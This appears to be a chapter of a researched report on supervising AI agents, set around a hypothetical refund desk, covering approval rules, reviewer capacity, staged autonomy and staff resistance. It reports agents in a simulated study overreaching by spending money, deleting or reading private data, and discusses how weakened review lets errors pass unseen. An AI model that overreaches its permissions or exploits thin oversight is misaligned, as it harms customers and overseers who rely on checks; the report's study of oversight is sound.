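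One group approved or refused every action as it came up and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. This group blocked 53.9%. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. It blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions, or 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, its rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every action. The gap between the third group and the model-assisted group was smaller and could be due to chance.

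People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules seldom decided anything. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of its overreaching requests, compared with 40% among people who had no rules. This difference can't all be due to strict people choosing "never" and so dropping out of the count. Of the 35 people with rules, 31 were asked about the lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% in the group without rules. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show why they were more lenient. All the groups felt similarly in control.

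The day was a simulation with nothing at stake, and some of the overreach was harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rules group later without random assignment, though the result was much the same without them. Still, the experiment suggests that a new control may not protect people who don't know how to use it. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every overreach action without blocking any necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Trainees could practise writing rules, see which actions each rule would have stopped, and revise them. On the refund desk, the company could instead write the firm rules itself.

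### What training adds to a good tool

Mitchell and colleagues want both developers to build pauses into the software at important moments and employers to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue. The benefit of training depends on what the software does. Suppose again that training raises the share of errors operators catch from 50% to 60%. A filter might stop 16 of the refund agent's 20 daily errors before anyone sees them. Alternatively, better marking of doubtful cases might put 15 of the 20 errors among the 480 cases that operators review, whereas a random selection would include 9.6 on average. The table shows how many errors would reach customers each day.

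| Software | Untrained operators | Trained operators | Errors prevented by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present software | 15.2 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Filter that stops 16 errors | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Marking that brings 15 errors to operators | 12.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |

In these invented figures, the filter helps far more than the training and leaves the training little to improve. Marking suspicious cases makes the training more valuable, because operators see more of the errors. A company with a limited budget should therefore buy a filter first if a reliable one exists, and train its staff first if the software can only mark cases.

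The trials so far can't replace these guesses. The traffic light nudge helped the physicians who saw it, but they had all taken AI training, so nobody knows whether it would have helped untrained people as much. A trial with four groups could find out by giving the improved software to half of the trained operators and half of the untrained ones. With 60 operators per group, it would need 240 people.

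Operators need practice even with a very good filter. After it has stopped 16 of the 20 errors, an operator who reviews 60 random cases a day sees a real error about once every four working days. The remaining errors are ones the filter could not recognise, so they may be the hardest to catch. Operators also still have to learn to settle half-finished cases and judge whether a widow deserves an exception, which the filter can't do.

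## Redefined job roles

The refund clerks used to open each claim, decide it and write to the customer. As operators, they check the agent's decisions and finish the cases it can't. A course can prepare them for these duties, but the company still has to decide how many cases they check, what other work they do and how to evaluate their work.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Programmers have gone through this change before most other staff. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Of the six tasks covered, only reviewing code took more time on average, and the increase was slight. Among the 88 engineers who rated their tasks both times, the balance shifted from designing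 and writing code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. Vella and Blincoe call the new part of the job "supervisory engineering work", which means directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. Most of these engineers used assistants that do much less on their own than current agents, so the shift has probably gone further since.

Some of the remaining work is difficult in a way the old job wasn't. Passi and Singh point out that when an agent completes 80% of a task, somebody has to work out whether the other 20% is routine work or a sign that the agent misunderstood the task. A refund claim that the agent left open may need only a phone call about a missing receipt, or the agent may have been looking at the wrong order.

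The pace of work also changes, because a clerk finishes one claim before opening the next, while the agent makes 125 decisions an hour whether or not anyone is ready to read them.

Operators also answer for decisions they did not make. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study, distinguishes AI systems that assist workers, who keep the authority to decide, from systems that make consequential decisions that workers then have to explain. A clerk who used to defend her own refusals on the phone may now have to defend one that nobody on the team has read.

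Her status could rise or fall. The title "supervisor" sounds like a promotion, but she supervises no people, and colleagues may stop coming to her as the expert on refunds.

The refund operator also gets less practice at deciding claims, which puts her skill at risk. Developers seem aware of this risk in their own work. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A refund operator would need her company's permission to do the same.

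### A new job or an extra duty

Some companies will ask staff to supervise the agent on top of their existing work. Suppose a clerk takes 50 eight-minute customer calls a day and now also has to check 60 of the agent's decisions. The calls fill 400 minutes of an eight-hour day, which leaves 80 seconds per decision if the clerk takes no breaks.

Redesigning an operator's job for supervising AI agents means taking away some existing work, reserving time for review, giving the operator the authority to act on what she finds, and changing her targets to match. The job description may look the same whether or not the company has made these changes, so the timetable is a better place to check.

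The refund desk's timetable doesn't yet pass this test. An operator who spends eight minutes on each of 60 cases fills her whole day with review, with no time to settle exceptions, take part in drills, follow up on complaints or rest. If the company more realistically reserves half her day, 240 minutes, for review, she has four minutes for each case.

### How much eight people can check

Eight operators with 240 minutes each for review have a total of 1,920 minutes a day. The table shows what they can do in that time, including in a busy season when the volume triples.

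| Decisions per day | Time per case | Cases reviewed | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | 240 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes | 480 | 48% |
| 3,000 | 4 minutes | 480 | 16% |
| 3,000 | 38 seconds | 3,000 | 100% |

Nobody can open the attachments and judge a claim in 38 seconds, so the operators in the last row are not really reviewing claims. To keep checking 48% of the cases at four minutes each, the company would need 24 operators.

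The team's own figures would not show the deterioration. If the agent still gets 2% of cases wrong, its daily errors rise from 20 to 60. Operators who catch 60% of the errors in their 480 cases still find about six a day, while the number that reach customers rises from 14 to 54. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which models review capacity, points out that an organisation's feedback responds only to the errors it observes.

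Cutting the time per case can also lead to worse decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners presumably know at least as much as they did before, so lack of time is a more plausible cause than lack of skill.

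*Queue & AI* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why reviewers accept some AI drafts unchecked. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the tasks waiting behind it. A reviewer therefore does best to check only the drafts that look risky, and the level of risk that justifies a check rises as the queue grows. That level falls if missed errors are more serious or checking works better. The paper models a sensible reviewer and does not observe real ones. The policy also depends on how well the reviewer can tell which drafts are risky, and she would miss a wrong date in a refusal whose neat summary made it look safe.

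Software can do part of the checking at any volume, but this only reduces the problem. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software checks a fifth of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If the output doubles, the share drops to 40%, because only the checks that need no human time increase with the output.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes among the failures of systems with many agents oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. The refund company should limit the cases each operator reviews in a day, and decide before the busy season what to do when the work exceeds that limit. It could hire more people, slow the agent down, or keep the agent's speed and reduce what it may decide alone. The last option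 requires knowing which of the agent's decisions are safe to leave unread.

### Handing over one skill at a time

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026), who work for the company Pheo, propose letting an agent earn autonomy gradually, with a separate level for each skill. The paper gives the conditions for moving between levels, which earlier classifications of autonomy mostly left open.

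| Stage | What the agent does | What the person does | What the agent needs to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Learns from records of people doing the work; produces nothing | Does the work and guides the agent | A set number of observed sessions and a person's authorisation |
| Sandbox | Writes drafts that have no effect outside the test | Reviews every draft | Fewer corrections than three review periods earlier; a correction rate below a fixed limit; enough outputs above a quality mark, if a validated score exists; a person's recorded authorisation |
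| Draft | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each output before it takes effect | The same conditions again, with a new authorisation |
| Autonomous | Acts alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions | No higher stage |

The system automatically moves a skill back to a lower level when the correction rate rises above a limit or when incoming cases differ too much from known cases. The agent cannot promote itself and has to meet all the conditions again to regain its level.

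On the refund desk, the agent might pay small refunds alone while an operator approves every refusal, and its replies to bereaved customers might stay in the sandbox, unsent. The company would set these levels for the whole desk, because without a common rule an agent's freedom depends heavily on who supervises it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%.

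The scheme's weakness is that it relies on corrections. Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent gets 2% of refusals wrong. Operators who catch 60% of the errors correct 1.2% of the refusals, and the agent does not move up. If the operators tire and catch only 40%, they correct 0.8%. The agent is now below the limit and appears to have improved, so it meets both conditions on corrections even though it makes as many errors as before. To guard against this, Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors from time to time. The company can then estimate the true error rate by dividing the correction rate by the share of planted errors that operators catch. Here 0.8% divided by 40% gives 2%, so the agent would not move up.

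Requiring improvement is also odd because an agent with a constant error rate of 2% has about a 40% chance of making fewer errors in a later period of 100 cases than in an earlier one. An agent that needed no corrections from the start could never show a fall in corrections. A limit on the estimated error rate, measured over enough cases, would be a better test than a trend.

Automatic demotion also requires enough staff to take over the agent's work. If the agent has been paying 500 small refunds a day on its own and loses that permission, operators have to approve 500 more cases a day. At four minutes each, that takes 2,000 minutes, more than the whole team has. A company that cuts staff as the agent gains permissions will not have enough people to do this work when the agent is demoted.

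Weber and Taneja have tested only a small part of their system. They had one AI model score another's answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. The test illustrates how the system measures quality and reacts when it drops, but nobody has yet tried the promotion rules with human reviewers.

In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and doctors' review is reduced in stages. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the AI renews that class alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors or other reviewers will then check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If doctors find no error in 250 prescriptions, an error rate above about 1.2% is unlikely. That limit may be good enough for a skin cream, but it is loose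 for a blood thinner, so the number of cases reviewed should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

The scheme has moved more slowly than the plan might suggest. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet. These results come from the stage in which people approve every request, so they do not show how safe the later stages are.

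### The terms of the job

Mitchell and colleagues list conditions under which people can do this work well. These conditions are proposals drawn from research on automation, and no experiment has tested them together on people who supervise agents.

The operator needs to know the work, as the former clerks do. Mitchell and colleagues also want approval to come from people who don't gain by it. An operator whose bonus depends on low refund costs should not review refusals, and a manager who saves wages when the agent moves up a stage should not authorise the move. Complete separation is impossible when the person using the agent also supervises it, as most programmers do. A colleague can still approve the few actions that would do serious damage.

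Targets should not penalize operators for checking carefully. Suppose the company ranks operators by cases closed. In 240 minutes, a careful operator who takes six minutes per case closes 40, while one who barely looks and takes two closes 120. The ranking would reward the second operator, who leaves more errors in. The company could instead drop individual case targets, plan the team's workload from the capacity calculation, and judge quality by the whole team's results on planted cases.

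Operators also need breaks and a change of task. The 240 minutes could be split into four one-hour blocks. Between blocks, operators could handle exceptions, take phone calls and decide claims without the agent. Nobody knows the best length for a block of refund reviews, but the company could find out by comparing how many planted errors operators catch in the first and last 15 minutes of a block. For tasks that run for many hours, Mitchell and colleagues suggest shifts, so that no one person has to stay alert to the end.

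The operator must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. This right is worth little if she is penalized for using it, so the company should not count the resulting backlog against her targets, even if nothing turns out to be wrong.

### What these jobs are like so far

Research on jobs that have turned into agent supervision consists mostly of surveys of programmers, and the results are mixed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% of developers said agents made coding more enjoyable, but those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to be less satisfied with their work (a correlation of 0.34). This doesn't show that monitoring caused the dissatisfaction, since dissatisfied people may find everything more demanding. The engineers Vella and Blincoe studied consistently felt more productive, but reported that concentrating without interruption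 was getting harder and that their work took increasing mental effort.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports on a survey by the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% had at some point felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. The researchers also found that AI can reduce the strain when it replaces routine tasks, so job design seems to matter as much as whether workers use AI.

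These findings may not carry over to a refund desk. Reid and colleagues observe that agents suit software because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified person has to assess the work. Refund decisions are more like legal work in this respect. Call centres would be a better comparison, but *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes the evidence on job quality there as thin. It raises the question of whether AI will take the easier part of such jobs and leave people with a stream of harder, more draining cases. If one refund claim in ten is difficult, a clerk who decides 60 claims a day gets six difficult ones, but an operator who receives only the claims the agent hands over could get nothing but difficult ones.

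There is even less evidence on pay. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* describes employees who direct and check agents without a raise or a new title, but it relies on a handful of interviews. Job advertisements show only the more specialised roles. IT Brew's *AI orchestrators are the newest in-demand AI role* counts 739 advertisements in February 2026 for "AI orchestrators", who coordinate and check a company's agents, up from about 53 a year earlier. It quotes one executive who believes the role will be permanent, because agents need supervision as junior employees do, and another who expects managing agents to be a job for about the next 18 months.

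It is also unclear how people will enter these jobs. Companies want supervisors who know the work, but people used to learn it on the simple cases that agents now handle. Some junior recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) already feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI. When one of the eight refund operators leaves, her replacement may never have decided a claim. The company could keep a training desk, where two new hires each decide 30 claims a day without the agent and an experienced colleague checks them. This would remove 60 of the 1,000 claims from the agent's work, and the colleague's time would have to come out of the 1,920 minutes.

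## Why staff resist AI agents

The refund clerks have given up work they were good at, they answer for decisions they did not make, and they may get no raise for it. Some of them will probably resist. Resistance means staff opposing, delaying or evading a change at work. The change may be good or bad, although managers often use the word as if it must be good.

### How the word became an accusation

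The psychologist Kurt Lewin used "resistance" to mean the forces that keep a whole situation as it is. According to Dent and Goldberg's *Challenging Resistance to Change* (1999), he meant forces that affect managers and employees equally. On the refund desk, these would include the daily targets, the software, the clerks' feelings and a manager's fear of a bad quarter.

Coch and French held that resistance comes from the context of a change and not from the individual, as Burnes (2015) points out in *Understanding Resistance to Change*. Later writers kept the word "resistance" but dropped this idea. *Revisiting "Resistance to Change"* (Cable and Bartunek, 2024) traces the word's negative meaning to the title of Coch and French's 1948 article on a factory experiment, "Overcoming Resistance to Change", which misrepresents their view.

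*Understanding and Addressing Resistance to Organizational Change* reports that resisters came to be commonly defined as employees who do not support what management wants. Under that definition, a manager who blocks a good idea proposed by clerks would not count as a resister. Warrick (2025) finds that most people still see resistance as an obstacle for managers to overcome.

Piderit (2000), in *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence*, warns that the label "resistance" lets managers dismiss valid concerns. Employees who object usually risk something, such as a promotion, so few do it frivolously, and some act on principle or to protect the company. Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008), in *Resistance to change*, add that the people leading a change help cause resistance by what they do and fail to do. But objectors are not always right, and workers sometimes mislead their employers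 about a new technique, as the football makers described below did.

### Refusing, evading, delaying and objecting

Staff may resist by refusing openly, evading quietly, delaying or raising a reasoned objection. An operator who tells her manager that she will not review the agent's cases is refusing openly. Quiet evasion looks like compliance. In Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), 13% of workers said they had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. *From Tool to Agent* cites research on warehouse workers who undermine the company's metrics while appearing to follow the rules. Staff who delay put the change off without rejecting it, for example by asking for one more trial period. Staff who raise a reasoned objection describe a problem to somebody who could solve it.

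Quiet evasion on the refund desk could take two forms. One operator might decide every claim by hand and record each decision as a review of the agent's. Another might approve all the agent's decisions without reading them, which would look like perfect cooperation. Most research on resistance measures how much people use an AI, so it would miss the second operator.

The same person can also respond to a change differently in different settings. Piderit describes an employee who supports a change in public but attacks it in the suggestion box, unsure how top management will take criticism. If a manager asks in a meeting whether everybody is happy with the agent, the answers will mostly reflect how safe people feel criticizing it.

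### Fear for jobs

In Fortune's report, 45% said they held back from AI because they feared becoming replaceable. People don't always give their real reasons, so an experiment is better evidence. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, one summarised research on productivity gains, and one research on job losses. The managers then answered questions about their plans.

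Managers who had watched the video on job losses were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to adopt AI or argue for it than those who had watched the neutral video. About two thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average. They also became somewhat less willing to hire, so they seem to have wanted to leave things as they were rather than to favor people over machines. The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, but it did persuade managers whose teams used little AI.

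The study measured the intentions of paid survey panelists minutes after they watched a video, and some of the effect may have worn off within days. But these managers already liked AI. A company that announces how many salaries its refund agent will save gives its own managers much the same message as the video, and those managers decide how fast the agent spreads.

### Lost skill and status

The evidence on skill and status is thinner. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees, most of them analysts, consultants and managers. People who thought AI threatened their standing tended to use it less deeply, but the link was weak and not consistently significant. People who said AI had added to their tasks used it more, perhaps because using it changed their work.

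Whether employees used AI at all depended more consistently on their jobs. Those with more freedom in how they worked and more varied tasks were more likely to use it, though a single survey can't show whether the job conditions or the AI use came first. Several of the researchers work for technology companies, and the employees they surveyed were mostly adding a tool to a job they kept. A claims clerk whose job rested on her expertise has more status to lose, so the weak association may understate the effect on her.

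### Fear of being judged

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as "dog" and "oven". After each answer, the worker saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was better than any of them managed alone. A human resources specialist would then rate them, and a good rating improved their chance of a second job at double the pay.

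For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. The other workers knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched. They switched on 26.2% of the pictures, compared with 30.5% in the first group, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be on the same task.

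The workers who felt watched did not become better at judging the AI. Almog calculated that cancelling 14% of the first group's switches at random would have reduced that group's accuracy by about as much. When workers could choose a quality for their public feedback, 25.8% of those facing disclosure of their AI use chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the rest. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference. Their fear of being judged for using AI was realistic, at least about people like themselves. When some of these workers later rated others, they deducted slightly more for adopting three AI suggestions than for giving one wrong answer, although they earned more by picking accurate partners.

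Almog's mathematical model explains the loss. A worker who wants only to be right should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, here 85%. If she expects a penalty for switching that feels as bad as losing ten points of accuracy, she switches only when her confidence is below 75%, so she keeps an answer she is 80% sure of when she should have switched. If evaluators instead reward agreement with the AI, a reward worth ten points leads her to give up answers she is 90% sure of.

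Sorting pictures for half an hour is very different from supervising an agent for years, but the model applies to the refund desk in two ways. If a manager can see how often each operator agrees with the agent, operators may reverse a few decisions to look independent. Because the agent is right 98% of the time, nearly all of those reversals would be mistakes. If the manager is instead proud of the agent and praises agreement, operators will let wrong refusals through. Managers should therefore see the team's results on planted cases but no agreement rates.

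### Pay that punishes the change

Sometimes staff resist because the change costs them money. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, invented a die, a metal cutting tool, that cut more pentagons for footballs from each sheet of artificial leather. It lowered total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. In May 2012 they gave it to 35 firms in Sialkot, Pakistan. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

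Owners who had not adopted the new die most often blamed resistance from employees. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece. The die slowed cutters down, at least at first, while the owner kept the leather it saved. Some cutters told their owners that the die was not worth having. The largest early adopter, which had bought 40 of the dies on its own, paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus instead of piece rates.

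The researchers then divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. In one group, they offered a cutter and a printer at each firm about a month's pay, $150 and $120, for showing the owner that they could use the new die. Of the 13 firms in this group that had not yet adopted it, five did so within six months. None of the 13 non-adopters in the other group did, although their owners got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. Owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation of the conflict over pay, so the money may not explain the whole difference. For a typical firm, the two bonuses cost less than one month's savings from the die.

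An operator who has to hit a target for closed cases faces the same problem as the cutters. Reviewing the agent's work carefully slows her down, while the shop and its customers get the benefit. Changing the target should help. But the die did not threaten the cutters' jobs, and a month's pay is poor compensation for an operator who expects the agent to replace her.

### Whether experience dissolves resistance

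Showing staff that an AI tool works does not always persuade them to use it, though managers often expect training or a trial to be enough. The University of Hong Kong (HKU, 2026) describes a medical technology firm whose AI tool cut market research from days to minutes and raised the response rate to sales emails from 30% to 55%. According to the firm's logs, most employees did not use the tool until management intervened.

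There is better evidence for compulsory use. Cao, Hu and colleagues, in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, studied sales staff at a large Chinese online school, where an algorithm suggested a teacher for each prospective student's trial lesson. Staff used it for only 20% of prospective students, mainly the least promising, according to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*. These students rarely enrol, whoever teaches them, so the staff kept seeing the algorithm's suggestions fail.

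For three weeks, some of the 171 employees had to use the algorithm, some could not use it and the rest chose for themselves. Requiring employees to use the algorithm raised their use of it over the following month by 15.8 percentage points. Use rose most among employees whose enrolment rates had improved most during the three weeks, and these employees also began to use the algorithm for promising students. Cao and colleagues conclude that people had learned how good it was, since habit should have affected everybody in much the same way.

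Using a tool therefore reduces staff's doubts only when those doubts are mistaken. The algorithm did about as well as the staff and saved them work. With a worse tool, the same three weeks would have taught them to avoid it. The staff also soon found out whether a student had enrolled, whereas refund operators rarely learn whether a decision was right, so a compulsory period at the refund desk should include a daily check of sample cases against decisions by experienced clerks.

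Charts by Cao et al. show that the experiment took place in 2019. It tested a simple matching algorithm rather than an agent that acts on its own, and it did not measure whether people feared for their jobs. Seeing an agent decide claims well would hardly reassure a clerk who fears for their job. Cao warns that pressure without a clear explanation can increase resistance.

### Why the survey headlines are weak evidence

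Press reports give much higher figures for resistance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, put the share of workers who "outright refuse" AI mandates at 80%. A week later, Lichtenberg's *Most of you are rejecting AI* (2026) explained how a similar figure was calculated. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Adding these together produced "roughly eight in 10" who were avoiding or rejecting it. But the 54% could include people who use AI every day and once wrote an email without it, and the 33% could include people whose employer has no AI tools.

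The figures on sabotage have a similar problem. A survey for Writer, a company that sells AI agents, found that 29% of employees had sabotaged their employer's AI plans. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) described this as a deliberate campaign by a significant share of staff. But ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* lists skipping AI training and refusing to use the tools among the examples of sabotage. An employee who tells her manager that a tool is unreliable and stops using it would therefore count as a saboteur.

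Figures on failed AI projects are even weaker evidence about staff. Vaid and Whillans (2026) state in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* that employees' mistrust is growing and that most company AI pilots have no measurable impact as a result. They give a reference for each claim, but mistrust and failing projects can occur together without one causing the other. A pilot can also show no measurable impact because the tool is bad, or because nobody measured anything before it began. Vaid and Whillans propose software that would predict how employees react to a change, so the explanation suits their product.

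Vendors' surveys can still suggest questions. For rates, a company should trust its own usage logs and planted errors before any of them.

### An operator who refuses to trust the agent

Suppose one of the eight operators stops relying on the refund agent. She says it misreads dates on foreign receipts, reading 3 April as 4 March, and refuses customers who are within the deadline. She now decides every claim from scratch and closes half as many as her colleagues. Her manager sees that the agent's error rate is still 2% and concludes that she is resisting.

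The operator and the manager could both be right about the facts. If 30 of the 1,000 daily claims have foreign receipts and the agent misreads the date on ten of them, those ten are half of its 20 daily errors, but the overall error rate is still 2%. An operator who reviews 60 random claims a day sees about two foreign receipts and finds a misread date roughly every other day. After a month she has a dozen examples, none of which would appear on the manager's screen.

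The manager can find out in a day whether the operator is right. An experienced colleague decides 60 recent claims that have foreign receipts, without seeing the agent's verdicts. At eight minutes each, this takes eight hours. The agent will have got about 20 of the claims wrong if the operator is right, but only about one if it handles foreign receipts as well as other claims.

If she is right, the company should take foreign receipts away from the agent until somebody fixes the fault, which would give the desk about four more hours of work a day. But her evidence does not justify deciding the other 970 claims from scratch, because the agent gets only about 1% of those wrong. She was right to raise the problem, but she would probably have distrusted less of the agent's work if somebody had checked her claim in the first week.

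### Telling a warning from an obstacle

*Decoding Resistance to Change* (Ford and Ford, 2009) concedes that resistance can be irrational and self-serving, but still calls it an important form of feedback. *Information technology implementers' responses to user resistance* (Lapointe and Rivard, 2012) calls resistance functional when it reveals a problem with the system and dysfunctional when it disrupts the organisation. The same act can be both, as when an operator halts an AI agent over a real fault. A manager needs to know whether an objection is true before weighing the disruption it causes.

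| Question | Sign of a warning | Sign of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Can somebody check it? | It names a kind of case or a particular harm | It stays general after the manager asks for examples |
| What does an independent check find? | More errors than in other cases | No more errors than elsewhere |
| Does the conduct fit the reason? | She distrusts the agent where she says it fails | She avoids it everywhere, or only where it makes her look slow |
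| Who else reports it? | People who gain from the agent, or customers | Only people who lose by it |
| What would change her mind? | A repair and a test that she accepts | No result she can think of |

These criteria are a proposal, and the independent check should outweigh the rest. The operator with the foreign receipts would fail the test of conduct and still be right. Motive is even less reliable. The Pakistani cutters had a reason to criticize the new die and were wrong about it, but a clerk who fears for her job has the same kind of reason to criticize an AI agent and may have found a real fault. The owners could not tell that the cutters were wrong because they relied on the cutters for information, so whoever checks an objection should not stand to gain from the answer.

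Some objections are about values, and checking a sample of cases will not settle them. If an operator says that the agent should not be refusing bereaved customers, the sample can show how often it does so, but someone with authority over the policy has to answer her objection.

Staff who expect to be punished for objecting to AI agents will quietly work around them instead. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that all is well, and the company loses the warning that complaints would have given.

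Lapointe and Rivard found four ways in which the people introducing a system respond to resistance: doing nothing, acknowledging it, fixing a problem, or trying to dissuade the resisters. Fixing a problem helps only if it is the one people object to. Repairing the date fault would satisfy an operator who cared about wrong refusals, but it would give an operator who fears for her job more reason to worry, because the agent could then work with less help from her.

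## Staff participation in the change

The operator who noticed the misread dates had to argue her case while the agent was already refusing customers. If the company had asked the clerks beforehand which claims are easy to get wrong, one of them would probably have mentioned foreign receipts. Participation means letting the staff affected by a change influence what it is or how it is made. It might improve the agent as well as reduce resistance, but most of the research deals only with resistance, output and satisfaction.

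### How much say, and over what

| Degree | What staff can do | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Hear the decision and the reasons, and ask questions | The manager announces that the agent starts in March and explains why |
| Consulted | Give their views before management decides | The clerks comment on a draft list of claims the agent may settle, and the manager chooses |
| Deciding jointly | Settle the matter together with management | The list takes effect only when the clerks and the manager have both agreed to it |

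A company can use different degrees of participation for different subjects, such as agreeing the operators' timetable with them but only informing them about the choice of supplier. A company's claim that it involved its staff is therefore informative only if the company specifies the subjects. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, who write about joint research by academics and companies, distinguish having a voice from having both a voice and a choice. They also consider whether the choice covers the goal or only the means. In the best-known experiments, at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia, workers helped choose methods, but top management had already set the goal of higher output. Refund clerks could likewise spend weeks designing a review screen without being asked whether the agent should refuse claims at all.

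An early Harwood experiment suggests that having a choice matters. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the factory, met a small group of operators several times a week to discuss what held back their output. They voted to raise it from 75 units an hour to 87 within five days, then to 90. Five months later, they were still producing well above their old level. Two other groups held discussions but took no vote, and improved only slightly. However, Bavelas had picked the voters from the factory's most productive operators. When his successor, John French, tried to repeat the experiment, he got "very different" results, which he attributed to his own inexperience in leading groups democratically.

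Staff can take part directly or through representatives. Eight refund clerks can all meet together, and each remembers different claims that went wrong. A call centre with 800 staff would need elected representatives. Representatives can have time to study a contract, advice from a lawyer or a union, and some protection from a manager who dislikes their questions. But they may know less about the daily work, and they can agree to terms that their colleagues dislike. The refund company could involve all eight clerks in setting the agent's limits and leave pay and job security to representatives.

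Managers can also restrict what representatives may discuss. Harwood's top managers first rejected a committee of workers and managers because they feared it would bring the factory closer to unionizing. They then allowed it on condition that it not discuss wages or hours, though they later consulted it on wages, overtime and holidays.

Consulting staff after the decision has been made amounts to informing them. If a shop has signed a three-year contract, announced the savings and fixed the launch date, the clerks' comments can change only details. Before calling a meeting, a manager can check whether staff could still affect the decision by writing down what would happen if every clerk objected. If nothing would happen, it is more honest to call the meeting an information session. Some questions can stay open after the purchase, such as which claims the agent may refuse, and the manager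 should tell staff which questions are still open. The EU's AI Act requires employers only to inform workers about high-risk systems, so a company can comply with it without giving staff any say.

### The Harwood experiment

Harwood often moved its workers to new or altered jobs, where they lost the speed they had built up. After these transfers, output fell, complaints increased and people resigned. In 1947, French and the personnel manager, Lester Coch, tested whether participation would help. For the test, the company slightly altered the jobs of several groups and set new piece rates (Coch and French, 1948, *Overcoming Resistance to Change*).

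| Group | Workers | Say in the change | Output afterwards | Resignations in the first 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressers | 18 | Managers told them and answered questions | Fell by about 20% and did not recover | 3 |
| Folders | 13 | Chose representatives who helped to design the job and set the rate | Back to the old level in about two weeks | 0 |
| Folders, two groups | 8 and 7 | Everyone helped to design the job and set the rate | Rose to about 15% above the old level | 0 |

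The pressers heard in the office that competition made the change necessary. They were hostile to their supervisor and to the engineer who had designed the new method, held back their output, and complained about the rate. A check showed that the rate was slightly generous. After 32 days the company split up the group.

Two and a half months later, Coch and French regrouped the 13 remaining pressers and gave them another altered job of similar difficulty. This time they all helped plan the change, and they quickly reached the required speed. This second trial is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because the same people reacted differently to a similar change. But five of the original 18 were missing, probably including those who had minded the first change most.

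The difference in resignations could be due to chance, but only barely. If three of the 46 workers had left for reasons unrelated to the experiment, the probability that all three were pressers would be about 1 in 19. Colleagues also influence one another, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of four groups than of 46 people.

### What else differed between the groups

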